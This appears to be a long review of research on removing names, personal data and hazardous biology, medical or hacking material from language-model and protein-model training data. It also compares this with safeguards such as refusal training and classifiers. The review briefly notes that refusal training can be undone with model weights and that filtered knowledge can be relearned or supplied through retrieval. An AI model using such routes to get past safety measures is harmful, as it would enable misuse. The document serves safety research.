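The table compares two models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and Wikipedia. The scores are percentages. They measure accuracy, except on FEVER, which uses F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

| Test | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (short factual statements), from memory | 33.8 | 3.7 |
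| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), from memory | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with supporting text | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, with supporting text | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions, with supporting text | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER (checking claims against evidence) | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench (spotting unsupported answers) | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

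Models trained on masked text gave almost no correct answers from memory, but they beat ordinary models on every score that involved supporting text. On LAMA, the supporting text raised the ordinary model's score by about five points and the masked model's by almost 42. The same pattern appeared in all seven pairs of models, which ranged from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

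The gain on PIQA is harder to explain, since questions about everyday physical tasks seldom depend on names. Cohen and colleagues suggest that masking taught the model to reason from context. A small model may also learn other things better when it doesn't have to store names. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In a pair of one-billion-parameter models, the one trained on masked text did slightly better on average across seven language-understanding tests but worse at telling apart the senses of a word (58.8% against 61.2%).

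To check whether any damage to the text would have had the same effect, the researchers also masked random tokens at the same rate. Average accuracy from memory fell only from 34.1% to 28.7%, whereas masking names reduced it to 2.9%. They also replaced names with random names of the same type. On Natural Questions with retrieved passages, this raised the score by only 2.4 points, compared with 9.2 for numbered placeholders, probably because a placeholder lets the model follow one person through a document, which random replacement may not.

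Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. An appendix gives a masked model 69.2% on CommonsenseQA, but no masked model scores above 48.3% in the main results. In a test of different amounts of masking, both the ordinary and the masked model average about seven points lower on questions with supporting text than the main results imply. The gap between the two models stays at about five points, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its exact size.

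### How much did the model forget?

The fall in closed-book accuracy overstates how much the model forgot, because the software masked names in the questions too. Even a model that knew where DiCaprio was born could not answer a question about where PERSON442 was born.

Other evidence suggests that the masked model also stored less about names. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify a named person or thing from each model's internal numbers. The classifiers were right 78.4% of the time for the ordinary model and 52.1% for the masked one, so the masked model had lost a good deal of this information, but far from all of it.

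A fairer test would put the real names back into the closed-book questions. The paper lists the masked model's closed-book accuracy as 2.9% both with and without masking at use. But it describes the experiment without masking only for questions with supporting text, so it isn't clear whether anyone measured the unmasked closed-book figure separately.

The masked model still did well when questions included names and came with supporting text. Its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, and its other scores changed by less than two points. It could process ordinary names without having learned much about the people named.

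Masking late in training was much less effective. When Cohen and colleagues continued pretraining an ordinary model on masked text, its closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. That score would be very hard to reach if the names in every question were masked, so the software may have treated the closed-book questions differently in this test. Either way, a developer can't expect a final stage of training on masked text to remove names the model has already learned.

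### Confidence with a document and without one

The masked model was also better calibrated on questions with supporting text. At 20 billion tokens, its expected calibration error was 0.076, compared with 0.104 for the ordinary model. Its Brier score was better too, at 0.171 versus 0.198. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.806 versus 0.768.

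This made it easier to decide which answers to trust. In a smaller experiment on LAMA, the researchers accepted only answers above a confidence threshold. Of these, 63.2% were correct for the masked model and 46.7% for the ordinary one. The masked model also gave slightly more correct answers overall.

The masked model also declined to answer more often. When given no evidence for or against the claim that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence, the ordinary model called it false, while the masked model answered that it had too little information. With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, the masked model declined to answer 21% of Natural Questions, compared with 12% for the ordinary model.

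The masked model did not reliably detect when it lacked an answer. In a test with a search tool, it searched on 56% of Natural Questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary model. It also gave fewer unsupported answers (13.2% against 21.5%), but it could have answered hardly any of the questions from memory, so it should have searched or declined almost every time.

The experiments did not measure calibration on questions about real people asked without supporting text. A model that has no information about someone is well calibrated only if it assigns very low confidence to its guesses. The results with supporting text can't show whether such a model would do this, because the passage supplies evidence for an answer. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark, so a general-purpose assistant might behave differently. They acknowledge that their largest training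 run was tiny by current standards and that an ordinary model may do better when no good document is available.

### Why little-known people disappear first

Language models are already much worse at recalling facts that their training data rarely mentions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% with around ten thousand. To check that the documents mattered, the researchers removed some of them and retrained a smaller model, which became less accurate on the questions those documents concerned.

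In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason why models get some facts wrong. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument relies on an old statistical result, that the share of observations that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays appear once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all, and the model can only guess them. The prediction applies to a reasonably well-calibrated model that always answers, so a model that can answer "I don't know" can avoid these errors.

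Neither study involved redaction, so the following is an inference. Suppose software has a 50% chance of masking each mention of a name. If a birthday appears twice with its owner's name, there is a 25% chance that both names will be masked and a 50% chance that only one will remain. If it appears a thousand times, about five hundred names will remain. Partial redaction should therefore remove every named mention of some little-known people and leave others with only one, while a model can still learn about celebrities.

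The experiment with different amounts of masking fits this explanation. Its models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 billion tokens, and its scores are averages over several tests.

| Share of detected names masked | From memory | With supporting text | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 43.1% | 55.6% |
| Half | 20.9% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Three quarters | 9.0% | 47.3% | 58.4% |
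| All | 2.9% | 48.1% | 60.8% |

Many facts link two names, such as a person and a birthplace. With half of the mentions masked at random, only about a quarter of the sentences stating such a fact would keep both names, but the model kept 61% of its closed-book accuracy. With three quarters masked, about one sentence in sixteen would keep both names, and the model kept 26% of its accuracy. Repetition probably explains the difference, since a fact that appears in many sentences is likely to survive in some of them. Cohen and colleagues did not report separate accuracy figures for common and rare facts, which would have tested this explanation directly.

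None of these experiments tests how well a model trained on redacted text understands real people. Such a test would need matched models and ordinary questions, with the names left in, about people ranging from the famous to the barely mentioned. The questions would have to cover more than isolated facts, because a model might give someone's birthplace correctly but confuse the person with a namesake, or be unable to explain why a public figure's remark caused a scandal.

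### Whose names the software misses

Redaction also treats people unequally because detectors find some names more reliably than others. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine detectors on 16,000 clinical notes. The notes came from 100 templates based on real hospital records, filled in with names that varied by gender, race, popularity and the decade in which they were popular.

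The detectors differed greatly in overall recall. A version of flair, the toolkit that Cohen and colleagues used, found 97.4% of the names, while Amazon's medical service found 92.5% and the widely used spaCy library found 62.9%. Most of the detectors also had statistically significant gaps between groups. On average, they recognised rare names associated with white people better than more common names associated with Asian people. They also had trouble with names that are English words, whatever the person's race. Xiao and colleagues further trained two of the detectors on clinical notes with more varied names, which improved both and narrowed the gaps.

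Large language models can also miss names that resemble other terms. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or medical syndrome. For example, a model may take the surname Adomite for a mineral because it ends in "-ite" and closely resembles the mineral name "adamite". They put the names into short, ambiguous passages and tested 12 models. Recall was 20–40% lower for these names than for popular American first names. The test used deliberately difficult names and contexts, so the models would miss fewer names in ordinary text.

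The names that remain in a redacted training set are therefore disproportionately unusual. Cohen and colleagues expected this in their own corpus, where redaction missed about 13% of names, and argued that it would matter little because rare names account for a small part of the corpus's facts. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a model from learning facts in general, but less reassuring if the aim is privacy, because people with unusual names get less protection and are also easier to identify. They are unlikely to benefit much from being left in, since a few stray mentions rarely teach a model anything useful about them.

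### Redaction in fine-tuning and in prompts

Redacting only the fine-tuning data is cheaper, and companies often do it before they train a model on customers' messages or internal documents. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) tested this at Amazon with two small pretrained models, BART and GPT-2. They used spaCy to replace names, places, organisations, dates and other identifying details. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, they replaced every name with the same tag, so two people in a passage became indistinguishable.

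Most tasks barely changed. BART judged the sentiment of film reviews equally well with original and redacted text (93.7% accuracy), and its scores for classifying legal documents also stayed the same. Its accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another fell by about two points. The exception was SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Here are the F1 scores:

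| Fine-tuning text | Test text | BART | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 74.9 | 55.8 |
| Original | Redacted | 60.2 | 48.7 |
| Redacted | Redacted | 57.7 | 48.7 |

BART's score fell by 17.2 points when the researchers redacted both the training and test data, and by 14.7 points when they redacted only the test data. GPT-2's whole loss came from redacting the test data. Most of the damage therefore happened because the redacted questions and passages had lost information, and redacted training seems to have added little.

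Pal and colleagues left out models fine-tuned on redacted text and tested on original text because they saw no practical use for the combination. A company uses this combination when it removes names from its training data for privacy but lets customers enter unredacted text. Testing it would also have been the best way to measure what redaction does to the model itself, though the result would have applied only to fine-tuning, since both models had already learned about real people in pretraining.

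Experiments with masked prompts are a different kind of evidence, because they don't retrain the model, but they show which information a mask destroys. One test gives each of seven people an object, describes a series of swaps and asks who ends up with what. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 100% on the original questions but 4.8% when Pal and colleagues replaced everyone's name with the same tag. It scored 93% when they left people's names in and masked only places, organisations and dates.

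Numbered placeholders avoid much of this damage. Deußer and colleagues tried several kinds of mask with GPT-4o mini on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles with long stories. The model scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with a general category such as "city" in place of each name, and 0.52 with the same blank marker in place of every name. Telling the model the text was masked made no noticeable difference. These results support the idea that the masked pretraining worked well with documents partly because each person kept a distinct label.

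### Medical records with invented names

Hospitals have an especially strong reason to remove names, and they often replace them with invented ones instead of placeholders, a practice called pseudonymisation. Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022) compared the options in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*, using more than two million Swedish patient records. They continued pretraining a BERT model on medical records after it had been pretrained on ordinary Swedish text.

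One version of the records had realistic replacements for names, dates, places, phone numbers and other identifiers. In another, the researchers removed every sentence in which their detector found an identifier, which shrank the data by about 19%. They compared models trained on these two versions with one that an earlier team had trained on the unaltered records. The table gives F1 scores for four of the six tasks, after fine-tuning on real records.

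| Further pretraining | Diagnosis codes | Medical terms | Drug side effects | Finding identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.183 | 0.910 |
| Real records | 0.833 | 0.858 | 0.199 | 0.941 |
| Invented identifiers | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.191 | 0.941 |
| Sentences removed | 0.833 | 0.854 | 0.199 | 0.929 |

Medical pretraining helped on every task, and replacing real identifiers with invented ones preserved nearly all of the benefit. This is expected, because a patient's name is almost no help in choosing the right diagnosis code. The result is good news for hospitals but weak evidence about general assistants, whose users ask about particular people. The starting model had already learned names from newspapers and Wikipedia, so a model trained from scratch on pseudonymised records might do worse.

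The same group later pseudonymised the fine-tuning data as well. In *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) fine-tuned 300 models for five medical tasks and made 150 statistical comparisons between different combinations of real and pseudonymised data. They found significant differences in 24 comparisons, where about seven or eight would be expected by chance. Eleven of the 24 favoured a model fine-tuned on real records, but none favoured the model pretrained on real records. No model pretrained and fine-tuned on pseudonymised data did significantly worse than one pretrained and fine-tuned on real data. The researchers caution that they compared only one pretrained model of each kind. For models fine-tuned on pseudonymised records, the test records were also pseudonymised.

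The clearest loss is in finding identifiers, the skill that redaction depends on. In the 2022 study, removing whole sentences lowered the score from 0.941 to 0.929, while using invented identifiers left it unchanged. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* reports a similar problem with models trained on medical notes with the names removed. These models beat general ones on three medical tasks but did worse on two tests of finding identifiers. The paper attributes the worse results to the training notes having no names while the test notes had invented ones.

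Models can also reproduce placeholders in their own writing. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) warns that this will happen with models trained on MIMIC-III, a public collection of American hospital records in which placeholders mask identifying details. Training on versions with realistic fake details instead made models better at detecting identifiers later, although badly chosen replacements could make them worse.

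Using invented names in a detector's labelled training examples can make it perform worse on real records. Vakili and colleagues describe an older experiment in which a detector had an F1 score of 0.728 on real records after training on pseudonymised ones, compared with 0.862 after training on real ones. In another, recall fell from 85% to 50%, mainly because the detector missed places, clinics and full dates. Similarly, models trained on less abusive text because of toxicity filtering became worse at recognising abuse.

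### Masking only phone numbers and email addresses

Many developers leave names in and remove only details with a recognisable format. Park, Han and colleagues (2021) did this when building *KLUE*, a set of Korean language benchmarks. They searched for 16 kinds of personal data, including phone numbers, email addresses, bank accounts and passport numbers, and replaced them with fake ones in the same format. The replacements affected 1.2% of their full pretraining corpus.

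They then pretrained two otherwise matched models with 110 million parameters on one part of the corpus, one with the replacements and one without. Most scores hardly changed. The F1 score for recognising names rose from 84.84 to 84.99, and the share of reading questions answered exactly right rose from 62.13% to 62.88%. Accuracy in deciding whether one sentence follows from another fell the most, from 81.60% to 78.50%. The F1 score for identifying the relationship between two named things also fell, from 65.25 to 62.79.

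Park and colleagues call the losses minimal, which is a little generous for a drop of three points. Still, fake phone numbers seem unlikely to make a model worse at logical inference. Two models trained from different random starting points can differ by a few points on such a test, and the paper reports only one pretraining run of each kind. Repeating the runs would show whether the loss is real.

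## Language models trained without hazardous or medical text

Developers who mask names or phone numbers usually hope the model will otherwise work as well as before, while those who remove text about weapons want it to become worse at one subject. But hazardous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. A paper on how a virus enters cells could help a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker.

The usual alternative to filtering the training data is to leave the knowledge in and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But post-training tends to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and anyone with the model's weights can often recover it. A model that never learned the material should be harder to misuse.

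### A filter for hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* tested this idea on biology. Researchers at EleutherAI (a nonprofit laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion had a larger share of instructions and specialist material, a common way to finish pretraining.

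The team had two tools, a word list and a small classifier that could check the pages the list flagged. A Llama model picked out the terms for the list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The classifier learned from about 198,000 labelled documents, and running it took less than 1% as much compute as training the model. The team then compared two filters with an unfiltered baseline:

| Filter | First 500 billion tokens | Last 50 billion tokens |
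|---|---|---|
| Strong | Word list alone, removing 8.42% of documents | Word list alone, removing 9.36% |
| Weak | Word list alone, removing 8.42% of documents | Word list, then classifier, removing 4.96% |

Even the weak filter is broad. In the last stage, the classifier cleared 47% of the documents that the word list had flagged (calculated from the table). Neither filter used the classifier in the first stage. If it would have cleared a similar share of the documents flagged then, both models lost a lot of harmless biology text in that stage. The team preferred this to letting hazardous text through.

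With the weak filter, the team replaced the documents removed from the last stage of training with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared as harmless. These shared some vocabulary with hazardous biology, and using them kept the proportion of scientific text about the same. Random web text would have lowered that proportion, and the model might then have got worse at biology simply because it had trained on less scientific text.

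### Chance-level scores on hazardous questions

The usual test of hazardous biology knowledge, WMDP-Bio, consists of four-option questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, which serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46%. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50%, so even that model did only slightly better on the original test than this strategy.

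The researchers therefore made two harder versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which had 1,076 questions, they gave the model each answer option separately and calculated the probability it assigned to that option, adjusted for length.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible options. With the options visible, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text.

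Some of the filtered models' remaining performance may have come from skill at taking tests. In another experiment, the team had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents to contain false information, then added them to the last stage of training. The team expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but it gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. False biology can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to spot likely answers. A low score on such a test is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks knowledge than a middling score is that it has some.

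Filtering had only minor effects on tests of general ability, including school and college biology, the other subjects in MMLU, everyday physical reasoning and LAMBADA, the last-word test on which toxicity filters had badly hurt performance in 2021. A cruder filter might have made the models broadly worse at science, but this one did not. However, these tests are fairly basic, and the unfiltered model was weaker than other open models of its size. The researchers warn that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect.

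People can also restore the removed knowledge by training the model on enough suitable text, although this takes much more training than undoing the post-training safeguards did. Or they can look up the information and give it to the model. The filtered models answered hazardous questions well when a supplied passage contained the answer, much as models trained on masked names could still work from documents. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this by opening a database of sensitive papers only to users it trusts.

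The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for tendencies such as abusiveness. Their evidence covers only biology.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

An experiment at Anthropic, published in the same month, had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They built the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool to keep the number of documents equal, so the replacements were whatever else had passed the filter, not biology or chemistry in particular.

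They tested hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the researchers counted only the part above 25%:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was about 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Each model's accuracy had an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the 33% reduction is uncertain by about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

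The percentage sounds large mainly because the unfiltered model scored only 33.7%, well below the score from picking the longest answer on the biology questions. A 2.9-point drop from such a low score is weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a model that could answer most of the questions.

At the chosen threshold, the filter did not make the model significantly worse at predicting prose or code, or at answering MMLU questions, including those on chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. More aggressive filtering lowered chemistry and biology scores the most.

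The team first compared six classification methods on documents that Claude had written for the test, some answering hazardous questions and others answering harmless science questions. A large model with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94, so the team combined the two, using the small one first and the large one as a second check. Surprisingly, the model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

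Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote. They ended up using only the small classifier. A classifier can score well on invented examples and still miss the text that matters, which is a good reason to judge a filter by training a model on its output.

### Removing medicine one token at a time

All these filters drop whole documents, even if the sensitive part is only a phrase. But models can learn from such phrases if they are left in. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages, some of which quoted French phrases, and the model picked up basic French.

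In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens from the training data. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. Biology was the most important subject to keep because the filtering was most likely to remove knowledge of it by accident.

They needed a classifier that could label single tokens, and nobody had a large set of labelled examples. They made one in three steps:

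1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. A Claude model read descriptions of the features in Google's Gemma 2 and picked out those about medicine. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features.
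3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This allowed them to label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

This process is too slow to label an entire corpus, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier combines two language models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" depends on the words after it as well as those before it. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model.

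The researchers then tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank marker. Loss masking keeps the sentence readable, but the model may still learn something from the medical words as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

One study compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same rise in loss on medical text, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less than document filtering did. This is the clearest evidence that a more precise filter does less harm to performance on related subjects.

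### A 7,000-fold compute slowdown

The researchers express the damage to medical knowledge as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss. Let $L_0(C)$ be the medical loss of an unfiltered model trained with compute $C$, and $L_f(C)$ the medical loss of a filtered one. If $C'$ is the amount of compute for which $L_0(C') = L_f(C)$, then

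$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}.$$

If a filtered model reaches a medical loss of 3.0 after 100 units of compute, and an unfiltered model reaches it after two, the slowdown is 50.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold and document filtering one of about 30-fold. Under the standard recipe, developers increase training data in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the size. A 7,000-fold reduction in compute therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. By this rough calculation, token removal left a 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model with 21 million parameters, and document filtering left it about as good as one with 330 million.

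The exact figure of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain. The smallest model the researchers tested had 61 million parameters, so they probably had to extrapolate to reach an equivalent with 21 million.

A huge slowdown can also correspond to a moderate difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown to a 19% higher loss. Loss is also a slightly unfair measure here, since the researchers never trained the token-filtered models to predict medical tokens.

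They therefore gave the largest models exam questions too. On tests based on Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not change scores in other sciences or the humanities, and the model followed everyday instructions about as well as before. Document filtering damaged medical knowledge less than token filtering on some tests and preserved other subjects equally well.

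Both kinds of filtering affected larger models more. This is compatible with the finding that larger models do better with looser quality filters, because a model that gains more from varied text also loses more when a filter removes the only text on a subject. It is unknown whether the trend continues beyond 1.8 billion parameters.

Imperfect labels weaken the effect considerably. The researchers found that a poor classifier could still filter well if they lowered its threshold to flag more tokens and had enough compute for pretraining. However, lowering the threshold also removes more harmless text from the training data.

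### Wrong answers and refusals

When the researchers asked common health questions, the models trained without medical text often produced fluent nonsense rather than declining to answer. One answer was that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and another was that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Claude judged answers from models trained with token filtering to be about ten times less likely to be correct than the unfiltered model's, though a caption in the same paper gives the difference as up to twenty times.

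A developer trying to block weapons advice wants the model's answers to be useless, but in medicine useless answers would be a serious side effect, because a worried user may not recognise a confident wrong answer. The judge scored relevance, coherence and correctness, so these results don't show how often a model answered "I don't know".

One solution is to train the filtered model to refuse. This might be harder if the model has learned nothing about what it should refuse, and models trained on less abusive text are worse at recognising abuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning each model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then giving it new questions of both kinds.

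Filtered models can learn to refuse medical questions, but this depends on the filtering method. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions hardly more often. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly, because the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

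The researchers think the token-filtered model is only refusing unfamiliar words. If so, it should struggle with finer distinctions, and another of their results supports this. Simple classifiers attached to the filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as those attached to the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss strokes but refuse questions about pathogens would probably have to leave some medical text in the training data.

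### Anthropic's doubts about filtering

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided not to rely on filtering training data to address the risk of chemical and biological weapons. He said that removing only the text directly about such weapons had relatively little effect on what models could do, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. Making a model truly unhelpful to an attacker would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that it became much less useful for science, he said.

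Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with search tools. Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the assistant's answers. It can update them when somebody finds a way around them. Wei acknowledged that filtering has one advantage other safeguards struggle to match, which is that tricking a model or stealing its weights can't reveal knowledge the model doesn't have.

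One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that people should see more evidence before deciding either way, and asked several questions about Anthropic's work:

- Had the company used a simple word list or a more careful filter with several stages?
- Had it replaced the removed pages with harmless ones on nearby subjects, or made up for lost science with extra training on safe data?
- How much useful knowledge had the models lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge?
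- Did the tests resemble textbook questions, or had experts designed tasks for a model working with tools?
- Had Anthropic run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones?

According to this reply, replacing the flagged pages with extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge in the EleutherAI project. Chen and colleagues had not tried to match the subject of the pages they removed. If Anthropic's later tests of broad filtering didn't either, they may have overstated the damage such a filter does.

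The published results fit Wei's account better than the tone of the exchange suggests. A narrow filter at Anthropic lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points, while the much broader filter in *Deep Ignorance* brought scores down to chance on one test. The two sides also set different standards. Wei was writing about making a capable model with internet access useless to an attacker, which is much harder than lowering a model's score on a quiz.

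Tool use could make filtering pointless for a company that controls access to its model, but only if the company's other safeguards are nearly perfect. Even a perfectly filtered model could search for the missing facts, so the company would need other safeguards to stop it from using them. Safeguards that did this reliably would also stop the model from using facts it had memorised. Current safeguards are not that reliable, so filtering is still useful as a second layer, though perhaps not useful enough to justify making the model poor at biology.

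The same reply suggested a way to avoid much of that loss. A company could pretrain one model on filtered data for nearly all users, then continue training a copy on the removed text and offer that version to registered biologists. The plan relies on the ability of filtered models to relearn a subject, but it requires the company to maintain two models and check who its users are.

Neither side has shown how filtering affects hazardous knowledge in very large models. Large models might reason well enough to infer missing facts from the remaining ones, which would make filtering less effective as models improve. The medical experiments suggest the opposite, but they only tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. EleutherAI wanted to study the question but lacked the compute. Anthropic could afford to study it, but Wei's post gave no figures. So far, the evidence for filtering is fairly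 good for small open models, but for the largest closed models it is mostly one company's judgment.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

A company that publishes its model's weights can't check requests or answers afterwards, so it has more reason to filter the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it released in October 2026. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks and kept general coding material.

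*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting security flaws during development. Moonshot traced this to security content in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed material from both stages and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

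In the test, the models tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. The uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still gained 47.7 points over K3, compared with 57.2 for the uncut version, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the skill must have come from elsewhere, probably from ordinary programming. Attacking software takes the same understanding of code as repairing it, so hacking may be harder to separate from useful work than facts about particular pathogens are.

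The effect may also be small because the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training. The company therefore did not redo pretraining on filtered data, so the model could still draw on whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. The models in the biology and medical experiments had no such earlier learning to draw on.

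Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that were better at hacking than any existing AI model, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the released version falls below it.

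K3.1 Pro looks strong at general coding. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. These results show that the cuts did not ruin the model's coding, but not whether they weakened it, because the comparisons are with K3 and rival models rather than the uncut version.

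The effect on defensive work is even less clear. Moonshot argues that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that few people check. But defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and removing security data could also make the model worse at finding flaws. Moonshot could measure this by giving versions trained with and without that data the same vulnerable programs and asking them to find and fix the flaws.

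## Protein models trained without viruses

Viral proteins are easier to remove from training data than text about dangerous biology, which is hard to separate from text about harmless biology. Public databases usually record which organism a protein came from, so developers of protein language models can leave out viral proteins with few of the classifier mistakes that complicate experiments on text.

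A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. Training software hides some of the letters, often 15%, and the model predicts each hidden amino acid from the rest of the chain, as *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* explains. Evolution tends to preserve the combinations of amino acids that keep a protein working, so a model that predicts them well has indirectly learned something about the protein's shape and function without being given any chemistry.

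Researchers use protein models to estimate which mutations a protein will tolerate and to design new proteins. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2025) warn that the advances that speed up vaccine discovery could also be misused, since the same predictions might help somebody alter a virus. Developers usually publish the weights of protein models, so filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards available.

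### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, released for academic research. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) describe how they filtered its training data. They collected about 4 million viral sequences that match almost nothing except other viral sequences, and added sequences from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They then deleted the 10.6 million training sequences that closely resembled any of these. Users can also prompt ESM3 with keywords for a protein's function, and the team removed 14% of these keywords to block prompts about viruses and toxins.

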